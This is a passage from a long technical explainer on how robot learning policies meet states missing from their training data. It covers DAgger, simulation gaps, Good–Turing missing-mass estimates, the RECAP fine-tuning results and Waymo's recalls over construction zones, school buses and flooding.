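They used reinforcement learning instead, which needs no labels. The simulator ran the policy eight times from the same state, and training favoured the actions from runs that ended with the bowl in the robot's hand. This raised success in simulation to 83%, and the robot learned to keep walking until the bowl was within reach. On the real robot, in rooms it had never seen, success rose from 17 of 30 attempts to 22 of 30 (73.3%). With so few attempts, the real-world gain could be due to chance, but it is the same size as the gain in simulation.

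This method also learns from states the policy reaches by itself, and the simulator lets every failure continue to its end. But if all eight runs fail, the program discards them because it has no success to compare them with. When the team started from the policy trained on only 5,000 demonstrations, the success rate never rose above 42%. A teacher's label, by contrast, can be useful even in a state from which the student has never succeeded.

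DAgger and reinforcement learning can also be used in sequence. In *GN0*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to navigate simulated buildings from verbal instructions. They first used DAgger to show the model the errors and recoveries that ideal routes do not contain, then used reinforcement learning. The labels in this task are probably easier to follow than those of a controller with hidden phases, because the right direction at a corridor junction depends mostly on the robot's position and destination, which its images and map can show.

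### What the simulator leaves out

A simulator can place a robot in states that would be too dangerous to try, but it varies only what its designers chose to vary. For FetchMan, these were the rooms, surface textures, lighting, camera properties, table height, bowl position and small disturbances to the commands. Li and colleagues had to add animated people to their scenes before their model could practise following a person, because the student's own mistakes cannot add people to a simulator that has none.

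Chen and colleagues' results show that a small gap in the training data can cause failures. Their training weather included clear sunsets, heavy rain at noon and wet roads at noon, while one benchmark tested the student in light rain or on wet roads at sunset. On empty streets in a newer version of CARLA, the student completed every route in the training weather but only 70% in the new weather. The teacher completed every route in both, because its map looks the same in any light. The teacher's labels would therefore have been correct at a rainy sunset too, but the student never practised in one. In the older version of the simulator, which drew its images differently, the new weather had almost no effect on the student. So whether a new combination of conditions causes failures can depend on details of the graphics that people don't usually think of as part of the task.

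The teacher's skill is another limit. In the newer version, in dense traffic and the training weather, the teacher completed only 46% of routes and the student 51%, so more labels from that teacher would probably not have helped much.

Simulated physics also differs from real physics, most of all where things touch. Rayyan and colleagues note that the contacts involved in handling objects are harder to model than feet on a floor. A simulated cup that tips over may roll or break differently from a real one, so the training data may include the state after the accident without closely matching the state the real robot meets.

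Success in simulation can therefore be a poor guide to success on a real robot. The finished FetchMan policy lost only about 10 points on the real robot, but two other versions of the cloned policy did far worse. One used a different image-processing network and the other represented its movements differently. They succeeded 42% and 45% of the time in simulation, but on the real robot each failed all ten attempts to walk to the bowl and pick it up.

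For now, human correction and simulation each cover some states that the other misses. The largest gains in Pixel-UMI came from correcting a real robot as it bent cardboard and wrapped a jacket around a hanger, tasks that involve contact simulators reproduce poorly. Simulation works best for errors that are dangerous but simple to model, such as a car leaving its lane. A hot pan sliding off a stove is both dangerous and hard to model, so neither method covers it well.

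## How much of deployment stays unseen after a given amount of data?

We can estimate how often a robot will meet states that are missing from its data, even though nobody can list them all. A hot pan sliding off a stove might be one. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out the main method at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, while breaking the Enigma cipher. Ecologists have the same problem when they ask how likely the next animal is to belong to an unrecorded species.

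The quantity to estimate is the *missing mass*, the total probability of all kinds of state not yet in the data. If it is 5%, the robot will meet a new kind of state in about one run in 20.

### Estimating the chance of something new

Suppose that each run presents the robot with one kind of situation, that kind i has probability p_i, and that the runs are independent. Kind i is absent from a single run with probability 1 − p_i, and from all n runs with probability (1 − p_i)^n. If it is absent from all of them, it adds p_i to the missing mass, and otherwise it adds nothing. Adding up over all kinds gives

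E[missing mass] = Σ p_i(1 − p_i)^n.

Nobody knows the p_i for a real kitchen, so we can't use the formula directly. The *Good–Turing estimate* needs only the data, and is the number of kinds that appeared exactly once, divided by n. For example, a robot clears one object from a table in each of 20 runs, and the objects are nine cups, five plates, three bowls, a phone, a banana and a child's shoe. Three kinds appeared once, so the chance that the next object is a new kind is about 3/20, or 15%.

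*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) explains why counting these singles works. We can remove one run and check whether the other 19 contain its kind. None of them contains the shoe, so it would have been new to a robot that had made only those 19 runs. Repeating the check for every run gives an estimate of how often a run brings something new, which here is three times in 20.

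The estimate is rough when n is small. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) shows that its average error (bias) is at most 1/n, but its mean squared error can be as large as about 0.61/n. A typical error can therefore be about 17 percentage points after 20 runs and 0.8 points after 10,000. Even after 10,000 runs, very small missing masses are hard to measure. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (Favaro and Naulet, 2023) proves that no method can guarantee a small error relative to the true value for every possible set of frequencies. For example, if no kind appears exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is zero whether the true missing mass is 0.01% or 0.001%.

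### Ten thousand rare situations

Suppose that 90% of a robot's runs are ordinary and that its data already includes every ordinary kind. The other 10% come from 10,000 rare situations, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per run. The expected missing mass is then

0.1 × (1 − 0.00001)^n ≈ 0.1 × e^(−n/100,000).

After 10,000 runs, the unseen share of deployment is still 9%, because only about 950 of the 10,000 rare situations have come up. After 100,000 runs it is 3.7%. After a million it is 0.0005%, and on average less than one of the rare situations is still missing. A robot that makes 100 runs a day would take 27 years to reach a million. A hundred such robots pooling their data would take 100 days.

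*The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2018) gives a limit that holds whatever the frequencies are. With K kinds and n runs (n > K), the expected missing mass is at most K/(en), where e is about 2.718. For 10,000 kinds and 100,000 runs the limit is 3.7%, the same as in the example, so the example is close to the worst case for those numbers. The limit exists because a kind contributes most when its probability is about 1/n. More common kinds have probably appeared already, and rarer ones add little even if they haven't. With 10,000 kinds, it can take up to 3.7 million runs to get the expected missing mass below 0.1%.

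If a policy can learn what to do in a state only from a label for that state, the missing mass also limits how well it can imitate the expert. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) studies this case with a cloned policy that copies the expert in labeled states and guesses in all others. With S possible states and N demonstrations, the policy's error rate on the states the expert visits is at most a constant times S/N. Over a run of T steps, its total reward falls short of the expert's by at most a constant times ST²/N.

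They also prove that no method does better than this in the worst case, even one that can ask the expert about the states it reaches, as DAgger does. Their proof uses a task in which the environment draws a new state at random after every correct action, and a single wrong action ruins the rest of the run. Each rare state has a probability of 1/(N + 1) per draw, close to the value that Berend and Kontorovich found to be worst. These states are externally caused, so they don't appear any sooner when the learner takes control.

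### When the rare kinds never run out

The 10,000 situations in the example eventually run out, but the situations that can arise in a kitchen may have no clear limit. They are commonly modeled with a *heavy tail*, where the i-th most common kind of situation has a probability proportional to i^(−a), where a > 1. Word frequencies in text roughly follow this pattern.

After n runs, most kinds with a probability well above 1/n have appeared and most of those well below it have not. The dividing line falls at about the n^(1/a)-th kind. The total probability of everything beyond the i-th kind is proportional to i^(−(a − 1)), and putting n^(1/a) in place of i gives a missing mass proportional to

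n^(−(1 − 1/a)).

Hutter (2021) derives this result in *Learning Curve Theory* to explain why large neural networks' errors fall so slowly as their training data grows. At a = 2 the exponent is −1/2, so cutting the missing mass tenfold takes 100 times as much data. At a = 1.25 the exponent is −1/5, and the same cut takes 100,000 times as much. The table compares these two tails, which assume infinitely many kinds, with the case of 10,000 equally rare situations.

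| Runs | 10,000 equally rare situations | Heavy tail, a = 2 | Heavy tail, a = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.0% | 0.7% | 17% |
| 100,000 | 3.7% | 0.2% | 11% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005% | 0.07% | 7% |

With a = 1.25, the missing mass is still 1.7% after a billion runs.

Early results can be a poor guide to later ones. After 10,000 runs, the robot with the a = 2 tail seems much better off than the one with 10,000 equally rare situations. After a million runs, its missing mass is about 150 times the other robot's. The difference comes from kinds of situation that were too rare to show up in the early data.

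The same formula may apply to people. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) reports that researchers had already derived it from data on debugging, assembly and repair work, where workers learn to handle rare faults last.

The missing mass shrinks at different rates for other tails. Hutter shows that it shrinks only in proportion to 1/n even if the frequencies fall exponentially, so that each kind is, say, half as common as the one before. Berend and Kontorovich prove that for any sequence that falls to zero, however slowly, some set of frequencies keeps the expected missing mass above it at every n. Nobody can therefore promise before collecting data that a given number of runs will be enough, unless they assume something about the tail. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2017) gives tight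 confidence intervals around the Good–Turing estimate if the tail is regular, in roughly the sense of the power laws above.

### Continuous states

The calculations so far assume that situations come in separate kinds. But the position of a cup on a table is continuous and almost never repeats exactly, so if only exact repeats count, the missing mass stays at 100% no matter how much data is collected. To get a useful number, we have to divide the states into cells and treat all the states in a cell as one kind.

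The number of cells grows very quickly with the number of values needed to describe the state. Describing a robot arm with seven joints and one loose object takes at least 13 numbers: seven joint angles and six for the object's position and orientation. Dividing the range of each number into ten bins gives 10^13 cells. A robot that recorded ten states a second, each in a new cell, would need over 30,000 years to visit them all.

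This greatly overstates the problem, because a good policy visits only a thin part of that space. In many of the cells, the object hangs in mid-air or the arm is inside the table, and others would require the robot to do something pointless. *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris, 2025) proves a version of this for policies trained by reinforcement learning. Under its conditions, the states these policies reach lie on a surface whose dimension is limited by the number of separate actions the robot controls, however many numbers describe its state. Measurements in four simulated control tasks agreed with the limit. If the states an arm reaches filled only six dimensions, there would be a million cells, and the robot could visit them in 28 hours.

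The proof assumes a very wide network with one hidden layer. It also assumes a fixed starting state and surroundings that always respond the same way, so all variation comes from the robot's own actions. Different objects, rooms and people add dimensions of variation that the policy doesn't control, and these are the hard part to sample.

The count also depends heavily on cell size. Ten bins across a one-metre table are each 10 centimetres wide, which is too coarse for picking up a cup. With 100 bins per dimension, even six dimensions make 10^12 cells, which would take more than 3,000 years to visit. How fine the cells must be depends on how well the policy generalises to nearby states.

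### When unseen states are inevitable

The common claim that a robot will always meet states missing from its data is mathematically true only under some conditions.

If infinitely many kinds of state have a positive probability, any finite dataset misses some of them, so the missing mass (the total probability of the unseen kinds) is always above zero. It still shrinks towards zero as the data grows, as long as the world stays the same. If states are continuous and only an exact repeat counts as seen, the missing mass doesn't shrink.

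In a fixed world with few kinds of state, enough data can cover them all. Suppose a warehouse robot handles 50 sizes of box, each making up at least 1% of the boxes. After 1,000 independent runs, the chance that any size is still unseen is at most 50 × 0.99^1000, or about 0.2%. Continuous states can also be covered if seeing a close neighbour counts. A bounded workspace contains a finite number of cells of any given size, so the unseen share of deployment again falls to zero as data grows, but this may take far too long if there are many cells.

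Between these cases, the chance of meeting something that was not in the data depends on the missing mass and the number of runs. With a missing mass of 0.01%, a robot that makes ten runs will almost certainly meet nothing new, but a fleet that makes 10,000 runs has a 63% chance of meeting something new.

### Runs that resemble each other

The formulas assume independent samples, but successive states in a run resemble each other. Pananjady and colleagues show that such dependence can make the Good–Turing estimate almost useless.

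Their example is a process that usually stays where it is. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely kinds of state, and at each step the robot has a 1% chance of moving to one picked at random, so it stays in each for about 100 steps. After 10,000 steps it has been in only about 100 kinds, and the missing mass is about 99%. Hardly any kind appears exactly once, because the robot nearly always stays for more than one step, so the expected Good–Turing estimate is only about 0.01%.

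Pananjady and colleagues correct for this by leaving out a window of neighbouring steps instead of a single step when they check whether a state appears elsewhere in the data. The window must be longer than the *mixing time*, which is roughly the number of steps until the process's state is nearly independent of where it started. The mean squared error is then about the mixing time divided by n, up to a logarithmic factor. In the example, 10,000 steps give roughly as much information as 100 independent ones.

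A simpler remedy is to count whole runs, as DAgger's sample-size bound does. But runs can also resemble each other. A thousand runs in one kitchen may cover nearly every cup there while providing almost no information about the kitchen next door. Estimating how much will be new in other homes requires counting homes, and a robot company may have data from only a few dozen.

DAgger changes the policy every round, so a Good–Turing estimate from the pooled data describes a mixture of all the policies so far, including early ones that nobody will deploy. One alternative is to freeze the final policy, run it afresh under deployment conditions, and measure the proportion of runs that contain a kind of state missing from the training data. This proportion needs no Good–Turing correction, but the test runs must still be independent.

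The changing policy also gives DAgger a second way to reduce the missing mass from states that the robot's own actions cause. Besides recording such a state, DAgger can train a policy that no longer reaches it, which lowers the state's probability and makes the lack of data matter less. For externally caused states, it can reduce the missing mass only by collecting more samples.

A tester who chooses the conditions can correct for that choice by weighting the tests. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) weights each test by the ratio of its probability in deployment to its probability in testing. If wet roads come up twice as often in the tests as they will in use, each wet-road test has a weight of one half. The ratio must be known and bounded, so the method can't correct for conditions that the tester left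 out.

Testers who check the estimate after every run and stop when it looks low enough are likely to stop when it is low by chance, which makes an ordinary confidence limit too optimistic. Li and colleagues also give a limit that stays valid however often one checks it. They tested it on recorded sessions of software-writing agents, grouping the failures into 538 kinds. They counted only new kinds of failure, because most new situations do no harm. The chance that the next session would contain a new kind of failure started at about 15%. Showing with 95% confidence that it was below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average.

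### Is 95% of deployment a blind spot?

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) reports a far higher figure for how much of deployment lacks data. It defines the blind-spot mass B_n(τ) as the total probability of states that appear fewer than τ times in n samples. With τ = 1, this is the missing mass. A larger τ also includes states that have appeared, but too rarely for a model to learn reliably.

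They then split a model's accuracy into two parts:

accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy in well-supported states + B × accuracy in the others.

This is an identity that holds for any division of the states into two groups, though Pal and colleagues call it a ceiling that the data imposes on accuracy. It sets no limit until we know the accuracy in the poorly supported states. If B = 95% and accuracy is perfect in the other states, overall accuracy could be anything from 5% to 100%.

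Pal and colleagues' main result is that B_n(5) is 94.9% in two unrelated datasets. The first consists of 1,674 short recordings from wrist-worn motion sensors, which a model uses to identify what the wearer is doing. The second is a public sample of 275 hospital admissions, where the state is the first four characters of the main diagnosis code. Pal and colleagues take the agreement as evidence that such gaps are a general feature of deployed machine learning.

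The 95% figure depends almost entirely on how finely Pal and colleagues divided the states. The 1,674 sensor recordings cover 12 activities, and at least five activities have more than 100 recordings each. If the activity alone defined the state, at most seven states could have fewer than five recordings. Those seven would hold at most 28 recordings in total, so B_n(5) would be under 2%. Pal and colleagues reached 95% by also splitting the recordings by sensor tilt and movement intensity. For 95% of the recordings to fall in bins of four or fewer, there must be at least 398 such bins.

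They show the same effect in a third dataset of 1,533 recordings from two people. Adding tilt and then intensity to the definition of a state raised the number of states from 14 to 44 and then 78, and the blind-spot mass rose each time. They argue that coarse bins give a lower limit on the true figure, since finer bins can only raise it. But with bins fine enough to separate every recording, B_n(5) is 100% for any dataset, so the limit is of little use without a reason to prefer one bin size.

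The hospital figure also depends on sample size. A diagnosis has to account for at least 1.8% of the 275 admissions to appear five times, and the reported 94.9% means that only 14 admissions had a diagnosis that common. A sample 100 times as large would probably contain many of the same codes hundreds of times. The match between the two datasets is weak evidence for a general law, because a different bin size or sample size would have changed either number.

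A separate problem lowers the 95% figure. Pal and colleagues present their measure as a Good–Turing method, but for their results they set each state's probability to its share of the sample, which gives states that never appeared a probability of zero. The missing mass of the 20 cleared objects would then be zero instead of 15%, and it would be zero for any other dataset too. The 95% is therefore the share of the recordings that fall in bins with little data, and does not measure how much of deployment is missing from the data.

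Blind-spot mass would be more informative if its bins separated states only when the robot has to act differently in them. Li and colleagues suggest a similar rule for failures, counting one as new only if the existing fixes would not have prevented it. For a robot arm, a red cup and a blue one could then share a bin, while a cup with a broken handle might need its own.

### What a clean record allows

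A team can also ignore kinds of state and just count failures. If a robot fails with probability θ in each independent run, it gets through n runs without a failure with probability (1 − θ)^n. This probability is 5% when θ is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after n runs without a failure, the team can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*.

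The robot that folded all 20 of its test towels could therefore still fail on about one towel in seven. (For so few runs, the exact limit is 13.9%, slightly less than 3/20.) Showing that a failure occurs in fewer than 1 in 100,000 runs takes about 300,000 failure-free runs under deployment conditions.

The rule applies to one kind of event chosen in advance. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2022) extends it to every kind that has not appeared, however many there are. After 10,000 runs, the limit is about 10/n, so one can be 95% confident that no unseen kind has a probability above about 0.1%. The combined probability of all unseen kinds can still be much higher. In the example with 10,000 rare situations, the probability of each is a hundredth of the 0.1% limit, but after 10,000 runs the robot still meets a new one about once in every 11 runs.

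## What do robots in service still meet that their data lacked?

DAgger's guarantee and the Good–Turing estimate both assume that future runs come from the same conditions as past ones. Those conditions can change while a robot is in service. Someone may rearrange the shelves, the rubber on a gripper may wear smooth, or other drivers may change their habits.

### When the world changes under a fixed policy

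Suppose a team measures a policy's loss while its state distribution is d_π. Then the site, the hardware or other people's behaviour changes, and the same policy has a new distribution, d′_π. The *total variation distance* between the two, TV(d_π, d′_π), is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one set of states. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no states in common. The loss after the change is limited by

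E[ℓ(s, π)] with s drawn from d′_π ≤ E[ℓ(s, π)] with s drawn from d_π + ℓ_max · TV(d_π, d′_π).

The change moves probability from some states to others, and TV is the total amount moved. In the worst case, all of the moved probability goes from states where the policy has no loss to states where its loss is the maximum, ℓ_max.

The earlier policy that failed on every wet road reaches this limit. If winter changed only the share of wet steps, the distance is 0.299, and that policy's loss rose by exactly this amount. The same winter would not raise the loss of a policy that steers equally well on both surfaces.

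Small changes in how a robot responds to commands can add up over a run. Suppose new tyres alter a car's response to a steering command at one step in 1,000. By the end of a 100-step drive, the chance that the car has left its old course is nearly 10%, and the total variation distance between the state distributions with the old and new tyres, averaged over the drive, can be about 5%. The calculation is the same as for compounding errors, except that the tyres cause the first departure.

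The bound also assumes that the right action in each state stays the same. If a town changes its traffic rules, a car may meet the same states as before but take the wrong action in more of them.

Earlier rounds of DAgger can't have sampled a road sign that didn't exist yet. The old missing mass doesn't include the sign either, because the sign had zero probability in the old environment. Only runs made after the sign appears can add it to the data, so coverage depends a good deal on what robots can learn while in use.

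### Practice and correction on the job

Physical Intelligence, the company behind the VLAs π0 and π0.5, has a method for this called RECAP. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe how it combines human-gated corrections with reinforcement learning. The team starts with a VLA pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and fine-tunes it on demonstrations of one task. Each round then has four steps:

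1. The robot attempts the task many times. People judge whether each attempt succeeded, and in some attempts an operator takes over to correct mistakes.
2. A second network, the value function, trains on all the attempts so far. It learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for attempts that fail.
3. A program uses these predictions to work out whether each action left the robot better or worse off than expected. It marks the better actions "positive" and the rest "negative". The operator's corrections always count as positive.
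4. The policy retrains on everything, including the mistakes, with the mark as an extra input. In use, the mark is always set to "positive", which steers the policy towards the better actions in its data.

When the Pixel-UMI team trained on whole corrected runs, the robot's mistakes entered the data as correct actions. RECAP can keep those stretches but label them as mistakes, and it can also learn from attempts in which nobody intervened. Amin and colleagues wanted to use such attempts because even expert operators correct inconsistently and can't do much about subtler qualities such as speed.

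The resulting model, π∗0.6, was tested on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. The robot had 200 seconds to fold a T-shirt or a pair of shorts, 500 for a button-up shirt, 200 to make a double espresso without a serious mistake such as a spill, and 600 to assemble and stack a box. On the two hardest tasks, the button-up shirt and the espresso, the data collected on the robot more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model fine-tuned on demonstrations alone. The success rate was above 90% on every task except the button-up shirt.

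It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the corrections. For the boxes, each round had 600 attempts without an operator and 360 with one. Successes per hour fell after the first round and had doubled by the end of the second. For T-shirts and shorts, the team used 300 attempts per round and no corrections, and successes per hour still rose by half over two rounds.

In another test without corrections, the robot had to fold one orange T-shirt with the collar facing up. The team always laid the shirt out in a way that the earlier policy had often got wrong. After 1,200 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. An error like this is close to ideal for learning from practice, because the team could reproduce it whenever it liked.

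The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours, and assembled boxes for use in a factory. Physical Intelligence's web announcement, *π∗0.6* (2025), reports 50 garments and 59 boxes. It gives the espresso run as 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., which is 18 hours, and breaks may explain the difference. Even if the robot folded all 50 garments correctly, the rule of three would allow a failure rate of up to about 6% on new garments in that home. A long day of making espresso in one place is good evidence that the robot can recover from its own mistakes, but weak evidence of how well it would work in a different café.

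Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the system still relies on people to judge the attempts, make corrections and reset the scene. A robot that meets something new at work therefore doesn't learn from it without human help.

### A second round that made things worse

The method does not always keep improving a robot. In *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap*, Sala Sisó, Silvério and colleagues (2026) adapted RECAP to a Unitree G1 humanoid that takes bags of crisps from a box on a trolley and puts them on a shelf. They tested it in a replica supermarket with a real shelf, trolley and boxes, and plan to use such a robot in a working supermarket.

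The first policy trained on 81 demonstrations, about 51 minutes in total, all with the same kind of crisps. For the two RECAP rounds, the robot worked by itself, and an operator stepped in only to correct erratic or failing behaviour. The team then gave each policy 50 attempts at shelving one bag without dropping it or hitting anything. In separate runs, the team counted how many bags each policy could shelve in a row without a manual reset.

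| Policy | Success | 95% interval | Most bags in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 32% | 21–46% | 4 |
| After RECAP round 1 | 42% | 29–56% | 1 |
| After RECAP round 2 | 22% | 13–35% | 1 |

The rise to 42% could easily be chance, but the fall from 42% to 22% probably isn't, since two equally good policies would differ by that much only about 3% of the time. Still, neither refined policy is clearly better or worse than the original.

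Sala Sisó and colleagues think the robot's own attempts had come to dominate the data. The data included 116 of these attempts, 75 of them failures, but the demonstrations still contained the widest range of correct behaviour. The team compared the robot's joint positions with the training data and found that the refined policies had drifted towards positions that were rare in the demonstrations but present in the combined data. The robot therefore did badly even though the data contained states close to these. The team suggests keeping a fixed share of demonstrations in every round.

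The number of consecutive bags dropped because the value function rated a bag on the shelf as the best possible state. Turning back to the trolley therefore counted as a loss of progress, and RECAP training discouraged it, although the robot could already do it before. The refined robot stopped after each bag until someone commanded it back to its starting position.

Several differences may explain why π∗0.6 improved and the humanoid didn't. Amin and colleagues used two robot arms on a fixed base and collected nearly 2,000 attempts for the boxes alone. The humanoid had far less data and had to keep its balance. It shifted its feet and turned at the waist, so the same shelf looked different from one attempt to the next. Sala Sisó and colleagues expect practice to help less as a task becomes more varied, which is discouraging because the method is meant to prepare robots for varied conditions.

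### Robots with paying customers

Figures from working sites are less precise. Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by Weave and Ultra, two companies that use its π0.6 model in their robots and measured their own results. All three companies have something to sell, and Weave and Ultra presumably chose results they were happy to publish.

Weave's robots fold laundry, including at a laundromat in San Francisco. Remote specialists intervene to make folds presentable, and Weave counts these interventions per full load. When Physical Intelligence included Weave's own data in the model's pretraining, interventions per load fell by 50%, and sequences of two or more missed grasps fell by 42%. Weave doesn't give the number of loads or the period, so the uncertainty could be large.

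Both versions of the model had also been fine-tuned, so the general data must have lacked something useful about Weave's robots, garments or sites. That fits the formal argument above, though we can't tell from the comparison which of the three mattered. Half of the interventions also remained.

Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses. The company reports 96.4% autonomy over one full shift but doesn't define the percentage. If it is the share of time, which is how Weave measures autonomy, people were in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. If it is the share of orders, about one in 28 needed help. When the robot struggles, a remote team steps in to make sure the order is right, so the customer sees fewer mistakes than the robot would make alone. These interventions become training data for the next model. A single shift also provides little evidence about problems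 that come up once a month.

### Do rare cases appear only in production?

Many people who run robots commercially think data from deployed robots is the only way to make them reliable enough. In *A Humble Pivot for Physical Artificial Intelligence*, Wulfmeier argues that nobody can predict rare cases and that they appear only in production. In his view, getting from an impressive demonstration to more than 99.9% autonomy depends on deployment, not pretraining. Wulfmeier is chief scientist at Nomagic, which sells warehouse robots and says it has collected millions of unusual cases from them. He adds that a new startup can't take this path, a conclusion that suits an established company like Nomagic.

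Part of the argument is sound regardless of who makes it. Finding thousands of rare situations takes a very large number of runs, and work for paying customers is a practical source of those runs. In production, situations also occur at their real frequencies, while testers can stage only those they think of. But "only in production" is too strong, because engineers can foresee some rare cases, such as a flooded road, and simulate or stage them. Wulfmeier's evidence is also thin so far. He reports that a Nomagic VLA handles selected difficult cases for a paying customer, but gives no failure rates.

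Customers won't keep a robot that isn't useful yet. Deepak Pathak, the chief executive of Skild, described this to the newsletter Understanding AI as a "chicken-and-egg problem", because robots need data to become useful and have to be useful to gather it. Skild develops robot models, and Pathak is betting on training in a wide variety of simulated settings, so he too has a commercial interest in the answer.

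Companies have partly worked around the problem. Nomagic surrounds its learned model with conventional control software that catches failures, and Ultra relies on its remote team. A startup called Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free so that it could record the work with cameras on the cleaners' caps and sell the recordings to robotics companies. These recordings sample real kitchens and bathrooms, so they help with states that have outside causes but not with those the robot's own actions create.

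Data from production has its own bias. Companies put robots where they already work fairly well, so most of the data comes from the easier sites.

### What Waymo's cars keep running into

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, solved the problem of needing data from deployed cars before it could deploy them some time ago. Its record shows what unfamiliar situations a large fleet still meets after a great deal of driving, although it isn't a test of DAgger.

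On average, Waymo's robotaxis crash less often than human drivers. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) gives the company's own figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, found 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (Jacobs, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*).

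These averages describe the roads and software they came from. The cars in the independent study did not use highways and tended to drive on slower streets than people do. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports that the crash rate in Austin, where Waymo was still testing, was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the sample there was small. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from old miles. Pooled DAgger data has the same weakness when a robot's software or hardware has changed since the data was collected.

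Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025. On 11 November 2026, the state barred its driverless cars from freeways after three of them had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

Waymo had already had problems with closed lanes. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which the company filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, describes six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane. By the end of June, every car that could drive without a person had new software meant to recognise construction zones better and give them higher priority.

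It wasn't enough to prevent at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November, listed in a later recall notice cited in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Waymo changed its software on 6 November to keep cars away from closed lanes, but a few days later three more cars drove into a closed lane. The company then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, a number given in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

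The arrangement of cones, signs and lorries varies from one roadworks site to another. By June, Waymo had at least 13 recorded failures of this kind, so its data already included closed freeway lanes, but the details of the autumn closures may still have been missing from the data. A lack of examples may not be the whole explanation. Waymo's filing attributes the earlier events to failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

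A failure like this can recur without much effect on the averages. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week, so eight incidents in just over five weeks is about one in 300,000 rides, though the rate per freeway ride must be higher. Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from these incidents, so they don't appear in the crash figures. They were still dangerous because construction workers were present.

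As a fleet grows, it can meet more new situations each month even as the chance of meeting one on each ride falls. Crashes can follow the same pattern. In 2025, accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled as the company put more of them on the road, while an analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) shows the crash rate per million miles falling.

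A robot can meet states that its data lacked because its policy has changed, even if the world has not. Waymo designed its cars to avoid blocking buses. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predict other road users' behaviour. After that release, some cars that had stopped for a school bus wrongly determined that they were blocking it and drove on while its lights were still flashing. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the feature was older, but the problem first appeared with that release. Data from the previous version could not have revealed the problem, for much the same reason that DAgger has to test each new policy on the states that policy reaches.

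Waymo's engineers found the fault by monitoring the fleet and sent a fix to all 3,067 affected vehicles in November 2025. A year later, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo deployed the fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

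Other cases involve familiar things in an unusual combination. One of the November 2026 recalls followed a collision in which a car was obeying a police officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Officers at junctions and blocked views are both fairly common, but training data can contain many examples of each without any in which an officer is blocked from view while directing the car.

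Waymo's cars also shut down during a power outage in San Francisco, one of several disruptions listed in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. An outage puts many cars into the same unusual state at once, so a missing-mass estimate can be right on average and still badly underestimate how many cars will need help at the same time.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in anyway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an interim measure in which Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. This makes the dangerous state less likely without new labels, because it changes the deployment distribution instead of the policy. However, the cars also gather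 less experience of flooded roads. On freeways, Waymo still gathers some of that experience by continuing to test with specialists behind the wheel.

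## Does a robot fail whenever a state is missing from its data?

Every Waymo ride includes some arrangement of vehicles, pedestrians and shadows that has never occurred before, yet nearly every ride ends safely. So the missing mass, the chance of meeting a new kind of state, is different from the failure rate. They would be the same only if the robot failed in every new state and never in a familiar one.

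### How far a label reaches

A policy can act well in a state without a label if a nearby state has one and the right action changes gradually between the two. Let s be the new state, s′ the nearest state in the training data, and d the distance between them. Let e(s) be the gap between the policy's action and the expert's in state s. Suppose the policy's action changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the expert's by at most L*. Then

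e(s) ≤ e(s′) + (L + L*) · d.

This holds because the policy's actions in s and s′ differ by at most L · d, and the expert's differ by at most L* · d. In s′, the policy's action differs from the expert's by e(s′). The gap between their actions in s can't exceed the sum of these three differences.

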